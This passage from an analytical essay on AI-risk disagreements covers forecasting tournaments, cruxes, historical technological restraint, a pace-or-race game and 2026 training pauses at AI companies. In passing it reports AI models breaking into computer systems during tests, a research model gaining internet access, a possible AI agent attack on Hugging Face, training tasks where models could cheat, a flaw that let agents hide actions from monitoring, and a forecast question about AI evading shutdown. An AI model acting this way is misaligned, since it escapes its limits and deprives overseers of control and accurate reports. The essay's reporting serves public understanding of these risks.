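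Even if the argument works, it applies only if an explosion is possible. Smith grants that pacing might let alignment research catch up if progress is steady. In his September introduction to Naam's essay, he called himself agnostic about whether an explosion will come. He also argues that steady progress will make AI look godlike within a lifetime and may be just as dangerous. If so, the steady case, where he thinks pacing might help, is important too. In his August introduction to the essay by Fist and Khan, he wrote that slowing AI could conceivably allow time for better alignment and tighter security at biological laboratories. His main fear there was that someone would use AI to design a deadly virus, which could happen without an explosion.

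Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion from Smith about the value of time. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he writes, “We need more time”. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A plausible double crux for the two is whether people could use a few extra years to make an explosion much safer. A change of mind on that question would give Smith a strong reason to want the delay, or remove Mowshowitz's main reason for wanting it. The exact date is less likely to be a crux for Smith, who makes the same argument about 2028 and 2032. Researchers can start investigating this question by testing whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

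## Testing disagreements with the people who hold them

Koçak and colleagues worked from recordings, so they could not ask their speakers what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how well people predict important events, put that question to 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 arguing and looking for cruxes in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and then published an account in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The two sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates of the risk hardly converged.

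### The 2022 tournament

FRI had already tried something similar on a larger scale. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade each other. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. Forecasts of human extinction are hard to study in this way because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022).

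Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The median superforecaster expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal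 standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, according to Longterm Wiki. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that actually happened. The experts' average was about two and a half times as high.

This record is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction, because a person can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that AI will not kill everyone. The record also shows that people can agree and still be wrong. Experts and superforecasters often made similar short-term forecasts about AI, and both predicted the Olympiad result at least five years too late.

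### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test this. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

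The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

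The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
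| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even the modest fall in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying attention. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or stop in capabilities research now seemed more likely. This person's forecast of the danger therefore depended on whether people can hold AI back, which is one reason the two questions are hard to discuss separately.

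The gap remained when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement either. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their accounts of the opposing case mostly matched what the opponents had written. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out an important claim. The concerned group's own list began with this claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

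### How conditional forecasts measure a crux

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming that another does or does not happen. For each proposed crux, the participants estimated three probabilities: the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that the crux event would happen, and the chance of a catastrophe if it did. The researchers used these to calculate the chance of a catastrophe if the crux event did not happen. They could do this because a consistent person's overall estimate must equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely the crux event is to happen or not.

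Take two hypothetical people, A and B, and an event Q that may happen by 2030.

| | Chance of Q | Catastrophe, overall | If Q happens | If Q does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 10% | about 1% | 5% | 0.6% |

The two sides are now 19 percentage points apart. If Q happens, both become more worried and the gap widens to 25 points. If it does not, both become less worried and the gap narrows to about 9.

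Rosenberg and colleagues use two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to the crux. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event:

Value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

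This is the accuracy, on a logarithmic scoring rule, that someone would expect to lose by keeping the forecast q when p is correct. The study uses base-10 logarithms. For A, the two divergences are about 0.012 and 0.016, and since A gives Q a 50% chance, the value of information is their average, 0.014. For B it is only about 0.002, but B is already nearly certain that there will be no catastrophe and so has less to learn. Knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to A and 0.025 to B, so Q provides about 6% of the possible information for A and 9% for B.

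A crux has zero value for a person if its answer would not change their estimate. For example, the data accompanying the study, in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include a sceptic who gave severe AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance, but put the chance of a catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

The value of discrimination is how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer:

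Value of discrimination = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it does not]

D measures the disagreement between A and B as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The weight w combines their estimates of the chance of C using the geometric mean of the odds. A gives Q odds of 1 to 1 and B gives it 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. The gap between A and B is now 19 percentage points. It would be 25 points if Q happens and 9.4 if it does not, so the expected gap is about 13 points. On the study's own scale, D is 0.26 now, 0.23 if Q happens and 0.12 if it does not. The value of discrimination, which is the expected fall in D, is therefore about 0.11, or 44% of the present disagreement.

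If Q occurs, the gap in percentage points grows but D shrinks, because the ratio of A's estimate to B's falls from about 20 to 6. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For policy, a move matters when it takes someone past the risk they would accept. If both A and B would support a slowdown at any risk above 3%, Q would change B's vote but not A's.

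### How little the cruxes explained

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four questions, including one about growth up to 2070. The table shows six of the questions whose answers will be known by 2030. Each figure is a median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

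| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | −5.4% |
| Two major powers formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | −2.1% |
| The computing needed for a leading AI result drops 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | −1.4% |
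| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | +1.5% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that experts accept | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | +2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | +10.3% |

The question about self-copying AI was the best at bringing the two sides together, and was the strongest such crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, called Blake and Yael in the report, the gap of 22.7 points would widen to 30.3 if evaluators found self-copying abilities and narrow to 19.2 if they did not. The expected gap is about 21.7 points. (The report gives 21.5 because it applies its logarithmic 5.35% to a gap in points.) Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where evaluators find no such abilities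 and the concerned participants become slightly less concerned. The sceptics would raise their estimates tenfold if evaluators did find them, but they considered such a finding very unlikely.

The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger before they worried more. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, which is roughly the kind of evidence they wanted. But the attack alone does not settle the question, which requires evaluators to find all three abilities.

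An international pause would lower the concerned group's estimate of the risk from about 25% to 9%, but would barely change the sceptics' estimate. The fall isn't the concerned group's estimate of how much a pause would help, because most participants seem to have forecast what the world would be like if the event happened, including whatever had brought it about. Governments that could agree on an enforced pause would probably be handling AI well in other ways too. Isolating the effect of the pause requires a forecast with everything else held fixed, which is harder to give.

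Several questions that people often argue about were useless as cruxes. In both groups, the median member's estimate of the risk of catastrophe did not depend on whether US growth would average 4% or more, or on whether the government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. People may still care about growth and testing for other reasons, but settling those questions would not bring the two groups closer on the risk.

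For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would come to give at least a 5% chance of extinction. The concerned group's question, which the median sceptic considered irrelevant, was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. These answers probably reflect trust more than conformity. If someone whose judgement you respect has changed their mind by 2030, you can expect something to have happened that justifies it.

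Short-term evidence could matter more than the small share of five per cent suggests. FRI did not ask how people would respond to several events together, and the percentages cannot be added, since an AI that can copy itself is also more likely to write better AI. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how far they could expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

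The forecasts are also unstable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to estimate the risk if AI caused two disasters of increasing size, their median estimate was 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%. People may also misjudge what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have very little effect, but several lowered their estimates that spring because politicians were paying attention. Each group had only 11 people, so the ranking of many questions could be due to chance.

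### The longer run and the underlying worldviews

The disagreement shrank when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned participants gave a 35% chance of such an outcome before 2100, whereas the sceptics gave 7.6% and thought most of the risk lay in later centuries.

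The similar totals reflect less agreement than they seem to, because the outcomes differ greatly in how bad they are. Two people can give the group the same total while one mainly expects extinction and the other mainly expects misery that humanity survives. How reassuring the similar totals are depends partly on how much worse one thinks extinction is.

The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software,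 and that society might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

Some disagreements did not follow the division between the two groups. Ten of the 22 thought that explosive economic growth, with world output rising by more than 15% in a year before 2070, would make a catastrophe more likely. Eight thought it would make one less likely, since it might show that people could control very capable AI. The other four thought it would have no effect.

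Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining disagreement comes from worldviews that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned started from what happened to many large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. One concerned participant described this as the difference between reasoning from default success and reasoning from default failure. A sceptic might say that four things must go wrong for humanity to die out and give each a 20% chance, which makes the risk 0.16%. A concerned person might say that three things must go right for humanity to survive and give each a 70% chance, which makes the risk 66%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they differ in which outcome they treat as needing a special explanation. The sceptics missed this point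 when they summarised the other side's view.

The conclusion about worldviews is the least secure in the study. FRI did not test whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments about other subjects. One commenter on its summary suggested that the group needs such arguments only because it is predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can point to history. Another thought the group's reliance on them might be special pleading. FRI lists as open questions whether the difference would appear in other debates and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse.

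Koçak and colleagues cite this study, but it cannot show that values play a small part in the debate on the pace of AI, because FRI asked people for forecasts and did not ask how much risk they would accept.

### Asking about values separately

The simplest way to find a disagreement about acceptable risk is to ask everyone to assume the same forecast. A researcher asks people to suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 1% and that a two-year slowdown would remove it but delay new medicines by two years, and then asks whether they would support the slowdown. Repeating the question at 0.1%, 5% and 20% shows the threshold at which each person changes sides. In the earlier example of Adams, Baker, Clark and Davis, these thresholds were given. By also asking for each person's own forecast, the researcher can work out who would still disagree if everyone accepted the same one.

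One of FRI's sceptics volunteered that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. These numbers are close to the two groups' medians on that question, 1% and 32%. If most sceptics felt the same way, the two sides could agree on policy even with very different forecasts. But one remark cannot show how common this view is, and the participant did not say what the policy should be.

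People do not always accept an assumption they are asked to make. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% may still think of it as tiny after being told to assume 10%. If researchers told half of their respondents to assume 1% and the other half 10%, and both halves supported a slowdown equally, the respondents might have ignored the number, or they might all think like FRI's sceptic. Asking them why they answered as they did would help to distinguish these explanations.

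A choice experiment tests several considerations together. Respondents choose repeatedly between two policies that differ in features such as the risk of catastrophe, the delay to new medicines and who enforces the rules. Researchers estimate from these choices how much weight people give to each feature. If each percentage point of risk lowers a policy's score by 0.6 and each year of delay lowers it by 0.2, people would accept up to three years of delay to remove one point of risk. A slowdown that removes one point of risk and delays medicines by two years would then score 0.2 more than no slowdown, and under the usual statistical model about 55% of respondents would choose it. If it removed only half a point, about 48% would.

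Researchers have used choice experiments mostly on narrower questions about AI. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked people in Denmark to choose between AI systems for use in hospitals. The respondents cared most that a doctor kept final responsibility, then that the system could explain its advice, and then that somebody had tested it for discrimination. We can learn little from this about attitudes to a global catastrophe. But it suggests that an experiment on pace should also vary who is in charge, because a value that the designers leave out cannot show up in the results. Respondents also risk nothing by their choices, and two groups with opposite priorities can cancel each other out in an average.

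In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A comparison group answers both surveys without the discussions. Suppose support for a slowdown falls from 60% to 50% among those who deliberate and from 60% to 58% in the comparison group. Deliberation then lowered support by about 8 points. If participants also score much higher on a test of facts, some of the original support may have rested on mistaken beliefs. The support that remains is more likely to rest on values, or on forecasts that the briefing did not change.

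The best-known example on AI is the forum that Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants were willing to let chatbots behave like humans, provided users knew they were talking to a machine. An ordinary opinion poll could easily miss the condition attached to this value judgement. But the forum concerned the behaviour of chatbots, and Meta, which makes them, helped choose the subject.

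A deliberative poll on the pace of AI would be harder to run fairly. Its organisers could check whether participants knew which safety laws were already in force, but they could not mark a forecast of catastrophe right or wrong. Participants might agree on a slowdown because they trusted a briefing that put the risk at 20%, or reject one because they trusted a briefing that put it at 0.12%. The organisers could instead give different groups different forecasts and compare their preferences, which would show how much the public's choice depends on a number that the forecasters could not agree on.

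## Can AI development be held back?

In FRI's study, one concerned participant halved their estimate of the danger from AI, partly because they had come to think a slowdown was more likely. People who call advanced AI inevitable would say this participant was mistaken. They may mean that nobody can change whether it arrives, when it arrives or what form it takes. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

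### Simultaneous invention

Much of the historical case for inevitability goes back to *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922), in which two Columbia University sociologists listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that once the preconditions for an invention exist, it no longer depends on any single inventor. Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, quotes their example of the electric railway. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to railways independently, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether this was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

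The list is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If OpenAI had never existed, another company would probably have built something like ChatGPT. The list is weaker evidence about timing. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone only a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily, but the gaps were often longer. Most of the 148 cases fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Inventions in the same decade can still be several years apart, so the list doesn't rule out slowing AI by two years.

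The inventors on the list were also free to keep working. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton writes that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Governments cannot easily undo the accumulation of knowledge and tools, but they can use funding and law to affect how much attention a problem gets. Because the list consists of inventions that many people were trying to make, it is little evidence of what would happen if most such people stopped at once.

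Ogburn and Thomas could not list inventions that nobody made. Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving inevitability convincingly would require re-running history several times and getting the same result.

Simultaneous invention is weakest as evidence that a technology had to take a particular form. Robert Fulton and James Rumsey are both on the list as inventors of the steamboat, but Fulton's boat had paddle wheels and Rumsey's pumped a jet of water out of the stern. AI has also taken more than one form. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggests in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that early funding for symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's frontier models, by decades. If Maas is right, funding decisions changed both the timing and the form of AI.

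### Selection by competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a better argument for inevitability in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He accepts that people choose their technologies but argues that military and economic competition limits which choices last. A country that rejects a powerful technology may lose wars or markets to one that adopts it, and then has to copy the winner or decline. This theory, which Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism, can explain why societies end up with technologies that few of their members wanted.

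Maas counts the 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns as a case of restraint, although historians dispute how complete the ban was. Japan's rulers could maintain this restraint while few foreigners threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired a modern army within a few decades.

Dafoe thinks the answer depends partly on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one design over ten years will find many choices that could have gone differently, while one who compares whole societies over centuries will mostly see the effects of competition. A slowdown of AI would last a few years, the scale on which choices matter most, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would have to withstand competition indefinitely.

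Like Vinge's argument, this one is weaker if every major power accepts the same limits and can check that the others keep to them.

### Three cases of restraint

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need further analysis. They include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that we undercount such cases because people forget the weapons that nobody built. People also easily assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

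Many of the cases are poor precedents for a deliberate slowdown. Cost, political infighting or bad luck stopped some of these technologies, and Maas finds that treaties, public opinion or real concern about risk were behind only a few. Three cases are more useful because people held back over risk or ethics.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. A laboratory that cheated could have published first, but publishing would have exposed it. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone an insulin gene used a piece of DNA that regulators had not yet approved, and the breach became public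 later that year.

Restraint on human cloning, one of Grace's examples, has lasted much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and nobody has since confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it. Cloning a human might bring a rogue clinic money or fame, but it would not give a government power over its rivals. A related case suggests that a lone scientist can still break such a norm. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies in China, and the world learned of them only after they were born.

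Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined it in signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the real cause only in 1992.

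| Case | Who gained by defecting | How detectable defection was | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A laboratory that wanted to publish first | Easy to detect after publication | Seven months, then years of strict rules |
| Human cloning | A clinic or scientist seeking money or fame | Hard to detect before a birth | Since 1997, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological weapons | A state that wanted a secret weapon | Very hard to detect | In the United States since 1969; in the Soviet Union, not at all |
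| Frontier AI | Companies, their investors and states | Large training runs are hard to hide, but better algorithms are easy to hide | Days or weeks so far |

Defectors have more to gain from AI than from recombinant DNA or cloning. Maas notes that unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked it. He judges these features absent or weaker in AI. Companies can make money by selling each new model, without waiting for superintelligence.

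Frontier training may be easier to detect than biological weapons were because it needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs to make them. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A data centre of that size uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide.

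Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They are largely right about copying and running open-weight models, which takes far fewer chips than training a new frontier model. But chips are a bottleneck for the training that supporters of pacing want to slow. The bottleneck could weaken as algorithms become more efficient or China makes better chips. Inspectors who found a data centre would also need to know what its owner was training there.

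### When pacing is the better choice

A game like Grace's can show why the gains from defection and the chance of detection matter so much. Two rivals each decide whether to pace or race. The numbers are hypothetical and measure how good each outcome is for the player making the choice.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is therefore better when p is above two thirds. Both players like mutual pacing best, but each will pace only if they trust the other enough to do the same.

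If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3p. This is always more than the 4p from pacing, because p cannot exceed 1. Each player now races whatever they expect the other to do, even though both would be better off if both paced. Reassurance is enough to change the outcome when racing alone is worth 3, but when it is worth 5, somebody has to change the payoffs.

Detection can do this. Suppose a player who races alone has a 50% chance of being caught, and being caught lowers that player's payoff by 4. The average payoff for racing alone then falls from 5 to 3, which restores the first version of the game. Early detection also helps the player who kept to the agreement, who can start racing again before falling far behind. If this raises the payoff for pacing alone from 0 to 1.5, pacing becomes the better choice once p is above one third.

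More rivals make trust harder. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of pacing, the chance that all four will pace is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold. One unreliable company could therefore lead several others to race even though they were willing to pace.

The probability p is a belief about the rival, and evidence can improve it. As in Grace's game, the payoffs combine beliefs about facts, such as how much safer mutual pacing would be, with values, such as how much a government cares about leading the world compared with avoiding a catastrophe. Circumstances affect the payoffs too. When the United States abandoned biological weapons, it still had nuclear ones, so it could give them up alone without losing much.

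In the first version of the game, believing that a race is inevitable can help bring it about. If both players think there is a 70% chance that the other will pace, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so they pace and get 4 each. If a commentator then convinces both that the race is unstoppable, and their estimate falls to 60%, pacing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Both race and get 2 each, and the commentator appears to have been right. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a line in which the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make the general point that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does “has real consequences”. In the second version of the game, the belief makes no difference because both players would race anyway.

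### The pauses of 2026

Four pauses in 2026 provide some evidence about how companies behave under competition. Three stopped or limited reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. The fourth delayed pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

| Company and season | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
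|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI, autumn | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
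| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stronger safeguards, not an incident |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced its first pause and said that the security work had caused great cost and delays to its research. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra six days after the restart. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the effect of the delay on later models is harder to see.

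OpenAI's competitors did not wait while it improved its security. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Astra scored five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on one widely used index and also trailed Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3. The pause may not have caused this gap, and Astra did very well on other tests, including tests of hacking. But OpenAI could not assume that its competitors would pause too.

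These pauses show that a leading company can stop at least briefly, even under competition. They are much weaker evidence that companies can slow frontier AI development as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused some of their training at the same time in the summer, but each was responding to its own incidents. An incident also gives a company selfish reasons to stop, since another could lead to lawsuits or new regulation.

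Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates one company's decisions from pacing across the industry, which it says should be verifiable. It also reports that in April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as tasks on which a model could cheat. A company may therefore slow part of its work because going faster makes the product worse, without expecting rivals to follow.

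Anthropic's winter delay is a stronger test because it did not follow an incident. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

So far the companies have decided for themselves when to resume training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI said it restarted on 1 October. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times'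 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A rival deciding whether to trust an agreement would want such fixes verified before training resumed.

Employees of the leading companies describe a situation much like the first version of the game. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them wrote that each company and country is “under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow”. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement, and in August he told reporters that OpenAI felt an urgency to prepare for “the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI” (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules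 post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Rivalry with China

Guthrie's claim that China will not stop is the most common reason for thinking the United States cannot slow down. China's reaction to Amodei's first essay on pacing neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that “fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition” would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a “Cold War playbook”, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

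These objections were mainly to how Amodei wanted the United States to treat China. He had called both for a global slowdown and for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies. China's leaders have also expressed concern about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

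The concentrated chip supply both helps and hinders an agreement. It gives the United States and its allies a way to limit training in other countries, and perhaps to enforce a deal. But if the chip controls stay in place, a Chinese official may see a proposal to slow down as a request that China slow down while behind, which is closer to a unilateral slowdown than a joint one. Amodei could reply that the United States needs a lead in case China cheats. Both concerns are reasonable, and an agreement would have to address both, for example by relaxing some controls as inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

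The American government has given China little reason to expect restraint either. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that “whoever wins AI, wins”. If he means this literally, he puts a very high value on being the only one to race, as in the second version of the game. He has also said that the United States opposes “any form of globalist regulation” of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

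The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. In late September they agreed to a “Super Intelligence Dialogue”, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither step limits the training of frontier models, so nobody has yet tested whether China would slow down if the United States did.

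### Observations for and against inevitability

The claim about timing is easier to test than the claim about eventual arrival, and Anthropic's delay is an early chance to test it. If the company finds its security inadequate in January and keeps waiting while competitors release better models, that will count against the view that competition always overrides restraint. If it resumes without meeting its own standard because it is falling behind, that will support the view.

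The White House accord offers another test. Its signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hiring auditors on time would be weak evidence that development can be held back, since it requires little sacrifice from the companies. It would be much stronger evidence if a company delayed a valuable model because an auditor reported a serious problem. The evidence would be stronger still if several companies delayed together and outsiders verified that they had stopped.

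The strongest evidence that countries can hold back AI development would be a written agreement between two governments to limit training, which both let inspectors check and which lasted after one of them saw a chance to get ahead. A secret training run like the Soviet weapons programme would be strong evidence that they can't, as would China refusing equal limits even after an offer to relax the chip controls. If somebody trained a frontier model on a few thousand ordinary chips, governments would lose their best means of detecting violations, and even countries that wanted to control the pace of development would have less reason to trust each other.

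## How fast will AI change the world?

Two people who agree that governments could slow AI may still disagree about whether there is any hurry. One may expect superintelligence within two years, while the other expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They may also be talking about different things: how quickly the best models improve, how much AI speeds up the research behind those models, or how quickly AI spreads through the economy.

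### Measuring the three speeds

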